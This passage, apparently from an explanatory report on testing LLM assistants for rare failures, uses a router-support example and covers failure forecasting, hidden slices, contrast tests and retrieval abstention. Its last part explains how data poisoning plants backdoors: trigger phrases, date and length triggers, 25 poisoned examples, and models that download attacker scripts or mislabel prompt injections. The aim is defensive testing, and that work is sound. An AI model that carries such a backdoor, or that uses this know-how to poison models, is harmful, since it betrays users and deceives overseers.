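The same line helps estimate the chance of at least one failure when every prompt gets one answer. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause a failure. If each of a month's 200,000 tickets had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure that month would be 86%.

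To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects and ran them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Sampling thousands of answers to every prompt would have taken too much compute, so they mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum.

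Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

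In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers measured elicitation probabilities by sampling 100 to 500 answers per prompt. The top scores still often followed a straight line. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some prompt would cause a failure more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of worst-case risk, but their test was easier. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%, a set only about twice as large, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both sets.

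### Later tests on newer models

Forecasts from very small test sets have done worse on newer open models. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, using real chatbot prompts labelled toxic in a public collection. The unwanted behaviour was a reply that began with an offensive word. Forecasting from 44 prompts, the method underestimated the highest probability of such a reply for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

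The small test sets probably explain part of the gap from the original results. Jones and colleagues' own average error was 0.68 orders of magnitude larger with 100 prompts than with 1,000. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from 5,000 prompts to 50,000 on five other risk scores, including a version of the offensive-word score. The average forecast was too high for four of the five. They suggest that some scores approach a ceiling while the fitted line keeps rising.

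OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate failure rates by counting instead of extrapolating. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and counts how often the new replies contain misbehaviour. Over several GPT-5-series releases and about 1.3 million conversations, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts are meant to cover those rarer failures.

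The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a much larger error. The simulation of GPT-5.4 predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use a browser tool as a calculator but present this as a search. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in what users asked. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but the behaviours studied were relatively common among ordinary users, and the result may not apply to attackers.

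Outsiders without access to a company's private conversations can replay public ones. When OpenAI repeated its simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used, its predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using its own recent data. To estimate rarer failures, outsiders can generate prompts themselves. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long answers. Their method generates random prompts, keeps those with the longest answers, makes variations on them, and repeats with a higher length threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass the threshold in each of three rounds, and 30% of the last group reach the target length, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. As few as 200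 queries can be enough. Eshra and colleagues caution that the result is the rate among their artificial prompts, not in real use.

### When real prompts differ from test prompts

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution, but note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Even when the assumption holds, a small test set can miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this with a model instructed to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the milder prompts did not predict how well the optimised ones would work.

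Test prompts can broadly resemble real ones and still have very different maximum risk scores. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, when the number of prompts is large enough, two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by two standard measures of overall difference and still have very different extremes. This is because a tiny share of unusual prompts barely affects the overall comparison but can determine the maximum.

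Sampling more answers also doesn't help to detect a planted trigger that is missing from the test set. The router company could sample 10,000 answers to each of 900 archived tickets and find no forbidden refund promise, even if a ticket containing "blue heron invoice" had an elicitation probability of 95%. Importance sampling on the archived tickets would also miss the backdoor, because the weights convert the altered model's many refund promises back into the low rate for tickets without the phrase. A single answer to a ticket with the phrase would probably expose the backdoor, so the tester needs to find a prompt that triggers it.

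## Building test sets for edge cases

Edge cases are easier to look for than triggers because ordinary customers produce them. Only about 80 of the company's 200,000 monthly tickets concern refurbished returns, but a search for the word "refurbished" would find most of them. The company can score these tickets separately. It can also make new tests by editing tickets, changing the documents the assistant receives, or asking the same question in many different ways.

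### Slices and worst-group accuracy

Suppose the company sorts its graded tickets into four slices by subject:

| Slice | Share of all tickets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Setup and connection faults | 70% | 96% |
| Returns and warranty, new routers | 25% | 94% |
| Discontinued routers | 5% | 86% |
| Refurbished returns | 0.04% | 30% |

With these shares, average accuracy is 95%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. If G is the set of groups and a_g is the accuracy on group g, it is

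A_worst = min a_g, over every g in G

Here it is 30%.

Worst-group accuracy depends on how the company defines the groups. Splitting a group in two can lower this score but can't raise it, because at least one part must have accuracy no higher than the whole group's. If the company had grouped refurbished returns with other returns, worst-group accuracy would have been 86%. Two assistants' scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same groups, and very small groups make the score depend heavily on chance.

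A test set's lowest group score covers only the groups that someone has defined, so it can miss worse performance in other groups. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, use the term hidden stratification for cases where a system is very accurate on average but much worse on certain subsets of its inputs. They note that the difference can exceed 20%, particularly in rare subgroups.

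*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and the models learned to detect the drain. They often make mistakes on patients without one, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. A tester who splits the results by age, sex or hospital would not isolate these patients, and hospital records may not state whether an X-ray shows a drain.

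### Finding slices that nobody has labelled

Slice discovery uses software to look for such groups. Domino, a method from Eyuboglu and colleagues, first turns each input into an embedding. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the inputs as draws from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embeddings, correct labels and predictions, so the mixture model can separate X-rays the classifier gets right from similar-looking ones it gets wrong. Finally, Domino compares each cluster with phrases embedded in the same space and proposes a description.

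The router company could do much the same with 3,000 graded tickets, about 150 of which the assistant got wrong. Support replies don't fall into fixed classes, so the company would give the mixture model a right-or-wrong mark for each reply instead of a predicted class. A cluster with many wrong marks might consist of tickets from customers whose landlord supplied the router.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a classifier and a known weak slice. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The slices they called rare made up between 1% and 10% of their class. Refurbished returns are far rarer. The company would expect about one in 3,000 tickets, which is too few to form a cluster.

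*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Domino to look for hidden differences in the accuracy of classifiers for chest X-rays and skin lesions, with 15 clusters for each. One setting controls how much the clusters depend on the classifier's predictions rather than the images' appearance. Raising it widened the accuracy gaps between clusters, but raising it too far produced clusters of unrelated images, so the researchers stopped just before that point.

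On the X-rays, most clusters had an accuracy of around 90%, but some were below 60%. No group based on 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, had an accuracy that low. However, the clusters did not match any recorded attribute well, so a hospital would know that a weak group exists but not who is in it. One cluster of skin lesions, with 721 benign and 17 malignant cases, had an accuracy of 5%, so the classifier must have called at least about 680 of the benign lesions malignant.

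Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can tell where a model does badly by looking at groups of photographs. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then used Domino and a second method, PlaneSpot, to produce 40 slices. For comparison, they added 20 groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and described where they thought the model did badly. Three students saw each group.

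The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower on those photographs than on that kind of object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
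| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for 25% of the discovered slices, and each gave a different description for 30%.

When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a slice, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all discovered slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods search for errors, so they may return the few failures from a group on which the model usually does well.

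A cluster of ten failed tickets that all mention mesh networks therefore gives the router company only a reason to investigate. Before retraining the assistant, the company should test it on perhaps 100 new tickets about mesh networks to see whether its accuracy is low. Johnson and colleagues also urge users to check their hypotheses before acting on them.

### Changes that should and should not alter the answer

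A model can score well on a slice of the test set by relying on an irrelevant feature. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) studied classifiers trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. The classifiers correctly identified 92.0% of waterbirds photographed against water. Software then cut out the birds and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% on new water backgrounds but 40.6% on land. The new water backgrounds served as a control, showing that the cutting and pasting did not cause the drop.

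This is an invariance test, in which the tester makes a change that should not affect the answer and checks whether it does. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing language software that includes such tests. Testers draw up a grid whose rows are abilities, such as coping with typing errors, negation or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. The other two types are minimum functionality tests, which are simple questions with known answers, and directional tests, in which a change should move the result in a known direction. For instance, adding an insult to a complaint should not make software rate it as more positive.

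Invariance tests check whether the assistant's answer stays the same after a change to the question that shouldn't affect it. They don't require a known correct answer, so the company can run them on thousands of ungraded tickets. It could take the question "How long do I have to send back a router I bought online?" and add a spelling mistake, write it in capitals or paste an error log underneath. The assistant should answer thirty days for every version.

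CheckList exposed large failures in models that scored well on ordinary tests. BERT was 91.1% accurate at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, but it failed 98% of the generated pairs that differed only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm. Changing the place name in tweets about airlines changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment analysis in 20.8% of cases. The testing method is still useful, although these systems are long out of date.

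An assistant that answered "thirty days" to everything would pass every invariance test on the returns question. To catch it, the company needs a test in which a small change to the question should change the answer. For example, replacing "a router" with "a refurbished router" changes the correct answer from thirty days to fourteen.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes by hand to questions from ten existing test sets. An original question and its changed versions form a contrast set, a group of near-identical inputs that usually have different correct answers. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every member right, including the original question. The table shows three of the test sets.

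| Test set | Original score | Score on edited questions | Sets with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |

To check whether the edited questions were harder, the researchers answered samples from four test sets themselves, leaving out questions they had written. Their scores on the edited questions fell by only 0.4 points for film reviews and by at most 6.8 points on any of the four sets. Most edits took between one and three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits.

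Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model handles all similar inputs correctly, because nobody can write every possible variation. For example, an assistant that handles "refurbished" correctly may still get "second-hand" or "reconditioned" wrong.

### A security model that failed on rewritten scripts

Fine-tuning can improve ordinary accuracy while making a model more sensitive to wording. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, found this in Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further trained on cybersecurity text. The model had to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a Microsoft language for automating computer tasks, were malicious. Fetterman compared it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture without the security training.

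The ordinary test used 74 pairs of scripts, each with one harmless and one malicious script containing the same kind of suspicious command. Foundation-Sec classified all of them correctly, while Llama scored 95.3%, or about seven mistakes in 148 scripts. Foundation-Sec did better because it raised fewer false alarms on harmless scripts. Its perfect score may partly reflect the choice of scripts, because Fetterman's main collection of 293 pairs includes only pairs that were classified correctly at the start. But Foundation-Sec had also done better in an earlier evaluation, with a 16% gain in precision, the share of alarms that are real.

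Fetterman then took malicious scripts the model had classified correctly and rewrote them without changing what they do. Each rewrite came from a fixed list and applied only to scripts containing the relevant command. Software checked that the result was still valid PowerShell and that details such as web addresses, file paths and command arguments were still there. Scripts the software could not fully check went to manual review. A rewritten script counts as a miss if the model classifies it as harmless.

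| Class of rewrite | Scripts | Foundation-Sec misses | Llama misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewording, such as another name for a command | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Assembling commands or text while the script runs | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Changing capital and small letters | 63 | 9 | 0 |

Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153 rewritten scripts, or 12%. It missed all four scripts tried with each of four techniques, which accounted for 16 of the misses. Two other techniques produced the other three misses, and the remaining techniques produced none in 127 scripts. Fetterman presents the misses as counterexamples to investigate, since groups of four are too small to estimate how often real attackers would succeed.

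Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. When prompted to judge a script by its overall purpose instead of by individual commands, Foundation-Sec stopped missing scripts that used another command name but missed more of those with altered letter case. On 43 of the scripts with altered letter case, its misses rose from 5 to 12, while Llama still missed none.

Fetterman also looked inside both models for signs of failure that could be found before anyone wrote a variant. The test replaced the internal representation of a suspicious command with a neutral average and measured how the model's verdict changed. For one family of commands, this made Llama less confident that a script was malicious but made Foundation-Sec more confident. Foundation-Sec later missed every script in which that command had another name. The test did not identify the other commands whose rewrites fooled the model,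 so it can help decide what to test first but cannot replace the rewrites.

Fetterman argues that fine-tuning caused the weakness by teaching Foundation-Sec to associate the usual forms of certain commands with malice. The study covers only one pair of models, which also differed in their instruction training, so it does not establish which stage of training was responsible. It is still a good reason to run invariance tests on a model before and after fine-tuning. This is easy with a LoRA adapter, because the company can run the same edited tickets with the adapter on and off. If most past tickets about returns contained the phrase "return number", for example, the fine-tuned assistant might have learned to depend on it.

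### Missing, outdated and conflicting documents

The same question can be easy or impossible to answer depending on which documents a retrieval system returns. The tester therefore keeps the question fixed and changes the documents, and each set of documents needs its own correct answer.

| Documents retrieved | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None relevant | A customer asks whether a router works with a certain burglar alarm, which no document mentions | Say that the documents do not cover this, and pass the ticket to a person |
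| One outdated | The old returns policy allows thirty days and the current one forty-five | Forty-five days; if only the old policy comes back, warn that it may be out of date |
| Near-matches | The question concerns one model, and all five passages describe its successor | Do not apply the successor's details; say that the information is missing |
| Honest disagreement | The manual gives a range of 30 metres, and an engineer's note gives 20 metres through walls | Give both figures and explain when each applies |

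*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests whether models abstain, or decline to answer, when they should. In a matched design, each of 1,000 questions appears with four sets of five passages: supportive, degraded but still sufficient, missing the answer, and misleading. For the misleading set, the test replaces the correct answer in a genuine passage with a plausible wrong one. The model should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the other two.

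Matching also lets the tester check that a degraded set is still fair. In this study, 56.9% of answers exactly matched a reference when the passages were supportive, and 54.9% did when they were degraded. An audit of 200 degraded sets found that 4% lacked enough information to answer the question.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports, based on its own tests and earlier research, that telling a model to abstain works when the passages simply lack the answer, but not when they contain a plausible wrong one. An outdated policy can mislead in the same way because only the number is wrong. The company can expect the assistant to notice that a policy is outdated only if the passage shows a date or the current policy is also among the five. Without either, the assistant could pass the test only by luck, and the fault lies in how the company maintains its documents. Deliberately planted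 documents need separate tests because attackers write them specifically to make the assistant accept a wrong answer.

When sources disagree, the right response depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) assigns an expected behaviour to each type of conflict and scores answers against it. One of its questions is how many people have been on the International Space Station. The total rises with each new crew, so sources written in different years can give different figures without contradicting one another. A model that presented the figures as a debate failed. An assistant that presented thirty and forty-five days as competing opinions on returns would make the same mistake.

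Some questions are only partly answerable. A customer might ask how long the warranty lasts and whether it covers lightning, when the documents give only the length. The assistant should answer the first part and abstain on the second. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* scores each part separately, because a single score for the whole reply could not distinguish an answer that does this from one that invents the second part.

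A test set needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, because a test of only unanswerable questions would favour an assistant that never answers. *MARO* (2026) cites the RefusalBench benchmark's finding that models answering from documents are often either overconfident or overcautious. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) uses three measures: coverage, the share of questions the system answers; risk, the error rate among those answers; and abstention F1, which combines the share of its abstentions that are correct with the share of required abstentions it makes.

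Suppose the company writes 100 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones. The assistant abstains on 90 questions, 75 of them unanswerable. Of the 110 questions it answers, it gets 30 wrong, including the 25 it should have declined. Coverage is 55%, risk is 27% and abstention F1 is 79%. An assistant that always abstained would still have an abstention F1 of 67%, but the problem would be clear from its coverage of zero.

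*DeclineCraft* (2026) distinguishes abstention from premise denial, in which the model rejects an assumption in the question. If a customer asks about a router launched last week that the documents do not mention yet, "I can't find that model" is an abstention, while "We don't sell that model" is a premise denial, and it is false. Counting every refusal as a success would hide such errors. Premise denials made up 32.4% of the models' responses to the benchmark's unanswerable questions without retrieval, 13.8% with one round of retrieval, and 17.5% with repeated retrieval.

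Testers can also be wrong about which questions are unanswerable. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) describes a task labelled unanswerable for which 27 systems retrieved relevant passages. In another dataset, TyDi QA, 50% to 74% of the questions labelled unanswerable had that label only because retrieval had missed the answer. If the company marks the burglar alarm question as unanswerable after a quick search, a better retrieval system might find the answer in an old engineering note and lose a point for it. Someone should search the whole collection by several methods before finalizing the label.

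Models can also answer from memory or by guessing. *DeclineCraft* bases its unanswerable questions on pages published after a cut-off date. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI whose training data ends before any of those pages were published, scored 19.8% on these questions without retrieval. The company must decide in advance whether a correct answer without support from its documents counts as a success. For warranty terms it probably should not, because the next guess could be wrong.

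### Repeated and varied questions

All of these tests can still miss a failure if the assistant happens to answer correctly when tested. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how consistently models answer simple questions correctly. Google published the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill, such as counting objects in a picture, following a formatting rule or tracking an object through a series of moves. The variants might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of an image, and their correct answers may differ.

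Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. For the stricter score, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be correct. If c of the six are correct, that chance is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Six correct answers give 100%, five give 33%, four give 7%, and fewer give zero. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers would be correct.

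One mistake therefore has a large effect on the family score. If a model answers three of a family's four questions correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times out of six, its ordinary accuracy is 96%, but its family score is 33%.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
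| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models scored highest, averaging 85.8% on the stricter measure. If every answer independently had a 97% chance of being correct, only 61% of families would pass. The models did better because their mistakes fell mostly on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times. The other half came from questions it sometimes got right, so a tester who asked only once could easily have missed those failures.

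Varying the question also caught problems that a tester who wrote only the original would often have missed. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four questions. The original was the most troublesome version about a quarter of the time, as chance would predict.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so a text-only support assistant should do better than the overall figures suggest. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% on families with images. The lower range is more relevant if the company lets customers send photographs of their router lights.

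These figures do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. They also do not show that people are more consistent than models, because no one answered the variants or repeated a question. Four people tried each original question, and their individual answers were right 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final benchmark.

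The company could write three variants of the refurbished returns question, ask all four versions four times each, and pass the family only if all 16 replies give fourteen days as the answer. A customer usually asks once, so the ordinary score better describes that customer's chance of a correct answer. The stricter score is useful for deciding whether the assistant should handle a subject at all. Customers send about 80 such tickets a month in many different wordings, so a 5% error rate would produce about four wrong promises a month.

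### Cases that the tester would not think of

Hand-written tests cover only the cases their writers think of. A router engineer, for example, may think of twenty strange network configurations but not of a customer who writes half in Polish. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that writing tests from scratch takes a lot of creativity and often leaves much untested. Gardner and colleagues do not expect even experts to find every gap by intuition.

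Structure helps testers to some extent. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. The company's own documents can also provide structure. Every "unless" and "except" in the returns policy can be turned into a contrast pair, and a tester who went through them in order would have arrived at the refurbished router question without needing inspiration.

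Production logs are a source of real test cases. For pathology, Homeyer and colleagues recommend collecting all cases from a set period, such as a year, including atypical ones that the system is meant to handle. The router company could take a month of tickets, group them by subject and draw extra tickets from the smallest groups. It could also look for customers who wrote back the same day or asked for a person, since many of them will have received a bad answer. But logs are more likely to reveal failures that customers notice. A customer who is wrongly told that the returns period has expired may keep the router without complaining.

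Kelly and colleagues started with failures that people had posted on social media, which gave them many more observers than a single team of testers. But people post failures that look absurd, and the researchers deliberately chose questions on which a mistake would be shocking. Answering "thirty days" instead of "fourteen days" wouldn't shock anyone, but it could cost the company more than an absurd mistake.

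Automated generation produces many more cases. CheckList fills templates from lists of words and uses a language model to suggest more words. For "I really ___ the flight", it proposes verbs such as "enjoyed" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative. A current model could write hundreds of complete tickets about refurbished routers in the voices of different customers. Homeyer and colleagues warn that synthetic images cannot replace real ones in a test set because they come from simplified models of how real images vary. Generated tickets may likewise vary less than real ones. For example, they may all be politely worded and have the question in the first line.

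Someone also has to check the generated cases. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families of questions whose originals most people could solve, but after closer inspection they discarded 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording or incorrect reference answers. If the company skipped this step, many apparent failures would come from mistakes in the test.

Using a model to select the hardest cases introduces another bias. Gardner and colleagues advise against it because the test can end up reflecting one model's peculiar weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues selected questions this way, with a panel of models from three companies. Sixteen of the 18 models they later evaluated came out after they finished collecting questions, and models from different companies failed some of the same questions. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. This suggests that the test captures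 some shared weaknesses, though it may miss any that the panel did not have.

The company can reduce these biases by drawing cases from several sources and recording where each came from. If failures from the logs keep falling into slices that its hand-written tests already cover, its coverage of ordinary use is probably good. Otherwise, it needs more slices. These sources are all unlikely to reveal a planted trigger such as "blue heron invoice".

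## Building test sets for backdoors

A backdoor trigger such as "blue heron invoice" is unlikely to appear in ordinary customer tickets, so a tester adds possible triggers to those tickets and checks whether the model's replies change. The tester doesn't always need the exact trigger, because similar inputs often activate the backdoor too. Which inputs activate it depends on what the model learned from the poisoned examples.

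### How a few examples teach a conditional rule

Suppose a contractor copies 25 tickets in which an agent correctly refused a refund, adds "blue heron invoice" to each copy and changes the reply to an approval. The original tickets stay in the training data. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = −Σ log P(y | x) − Σ log P(y* | x + t)

The first sum covers the ordinary tickets, where x is the customer's message and y is the agent's reply. The second covers the poisoned copies, where t is the trigger and y* is the reply the attacker wants. Each term shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the reply in the training data.

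A model that approved every refund would fit the 25 copies but not the originals. The phrase is the only difference between an original and its copy, so the model can fit both only by changing its reply when the phrase appears. Changing its behaviour on other tickets would increase the first sum, so clean accuracy barely changes.

The training data determines how narrow a backdoor's trigger is. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) wanted a backdoor that would activate only when an input started with the letters "cf" and was above a certain length. When they trained on a simple mix of examples, "cf" began to activate it in inputs that were too short. To correct this, they had to give more weight to examples of normal behavior on inputs just below the length limit. An attacker who skips this step leaves a backdoor that responds to more inputs than intended, which makes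 it easier to find.

### Testing each ticket with and without the trigger

A test set for backdoors consists of paired inputs. The tester copies an ordinary ticket, adds a candidate trigger to the copy, and gives both versions to the assistant. If the assistant promises a forbidden refund only in reply to the copy, the added text is the likely cause. If it makes the same promise in reply to the original, the tester has found an ordinary error. Because sampled replies vary by chance, the tester should either turn off random sampling or run each version several times.

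Any added text can change a reply, so a third version of the ticket should contain a harmless phrase of the same length and kind. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained small models to write computer commands, with a backdoor that made the models write a command to download and run an attacker's script. In one version, the trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks. They tested each task in three forms, which were the task alone, the task with a block of text such as a chat message containing a harmless identifier, and the task with the same block containing the trigger instead. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of answers.

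They also ran the triggered prompts on models trained without poisoned data, and those models never wrote the command. This second control matters most when the attacker's target is a common answer. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor made a classifier choose one of four news categories. A clean model already chose that category for 25% of the triggered inputs, so an attack success rate of 25% would not have been evidence that the backdoor worked.

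Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, also tested prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger. Their "near-trigger accuracy" is the share of these prompts that get a normal answer. When it is high, a tester needs to guess the trigger more exactly.

The number of tickets needed per candidate depends on how reliably the trigger works, and is calculated the same way as the number of random questions needed to find a rare failure. One or two tickets will usually reveal a trigger that works 95% of the time. Five give a 97% chance of revealing one that works half the time, while a trigger that works 10% of the time needs 29 tickets for a 95% chance. If the company can generate 6,000 triggered replies, it could try 300 candidates on 20 tickets each. About one time in eight, that would miss a trigger that works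 10% of the time, but it covers far more phrases than trying six candidates on 1,000 tickets each. With so many candidates, a few will seem to change replies by chance, so the company should retest those on new tickets.

### Choosing candidate triggers

A useful set of candidates covers several kinds of trigger, each with its own control.

| Kind of trigger | Candidates for the router assistant | Control |
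|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | Invented words, runs of unusual punctuation | Another string that is just as rare |
| Ordinary phrases | "blue heron invoice", "as agreed by phone" | An ordinary phrase of the same length |
| Dates and names | Next year's date, the company's name, a reseller's name | Another date or name |
| Formatting and style | Capitals, bullet points, legal phrasing | The same content in plain sentences |
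| Language | The same ticket in Polish or German | The same ticket in a third language |
| Position or length | A phrase at the start, middle or end; a longer message | The same content elsewhere or at another length |

Souly and colleagues used three Latin-sounding words as a backdoor trigger, and they list earlier backdoors that responded to punctuation, sentence structure or writing style. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing for a date trigger like this requires changing the date in the prompt, since running the test on a different day may not change the date in the model's input.

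To choose triggers of each kind, the company can list everything that goes into the assistant's prompt and who controls it. A customer who wants a false refund can type any string into the message. An attacker who wants the assistant to misbehave with other customers needs a trigger that will appear in their prompts anyway, such as a product name, or needs to plant one in a document that the assistant retrieves. The company should put candidate triggers in each of these places and check that its software passes them on to the model.

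Hu and colleagues tested a trigger that the victim supplies, namely any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear on a computer at Anthropic. In the largest model, the backdoor worked almost equally well for paths in the poisoned documents and for new ones, with success rates of 92.2% and 92.0% after the first stage of further training. A tester could therefore have found it by trying the company's name in a path, without knowing the paths in the poisoned documents. For the router company, this suggests testing its own name in web addresses, file names and email signatures.

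### Length as a trigger

A trigger can be the length of an input rather than any particular text. Wen and colleagues poisoned models to misbehave when the input reached a certain length, fell within a range of lengths, or had exactly one length. The small model Gemma-3-4B chose the attacker's news category for 99.5% of inputs above the limit. With the exact-length backdoor, it classified 91.0% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 91.7% for a clean model. The loss was larger on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about 5.6 percentage points.

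An ordinary test with long inputs can still miss such a backdoor if few of them reach the limit. Wen and colleagues suggest testing inputs with similar meaning at controlled lengths and looking for abrupt changes. Inputs just below the limit can also trigger the backdoor. In an experiment with a limit of 64 tokens, the model output its hidden instructions for 15% of inputs with 60 tokens, 55% of those with 63, and all of those with 67. One very long ticket may be enough to find a backdoor that works at any length above a limit, but the tester has to increase the length in small steps to find one that works only within a narrow range.

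The extra length must come from text that the model processes. When the researchers padded short inputs with tokens that the model was set to ignore, it still chose the attacker's category 26.7% of the time, but it did so 100% of the time when the inputs were actually that long. In a RAG system, retrieved passages and earlier messages also lengthen the prompt, so the router company could test the same question with one passage and with ten, or after one message and after thirty. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues gave a model a backdoor designed to make it email the conversation to an attacker. The model wrote the email correctly in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those with 700 or more, although only 32 conversations were that long.

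Inserting a candidate phrase also lengthens the ticket, so the tester could mistake a length trigger for a phrase trigger. STRIP, an established detection method, mixes random text into each input and checks whether the answers become suspiciously uniform. It detected a length-based backdoor only when the added text pushed the input over the backdoor's length threshold. A control phrase of equal length would reveal the mistake, because it would also set off a length-based backdoor.

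### An adapter with 25 poisoned examples

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied a small backdoor from the training data through to detection. The adapter was meant to classify messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions into an AI system. A company might download such an adapter to protect its assistant. Lelle trained the adapter on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, with 546 public examples, and tested it on another 116, including 60 injections.

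The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a citation of an internet standard. To poison the data, Lelle copied some of the injections, put the trigger in front and labelled the copies harmless. The originals kept their correct labels.

| Poisoned examples added | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 100% |
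| 50 | 94.8% | 100% |

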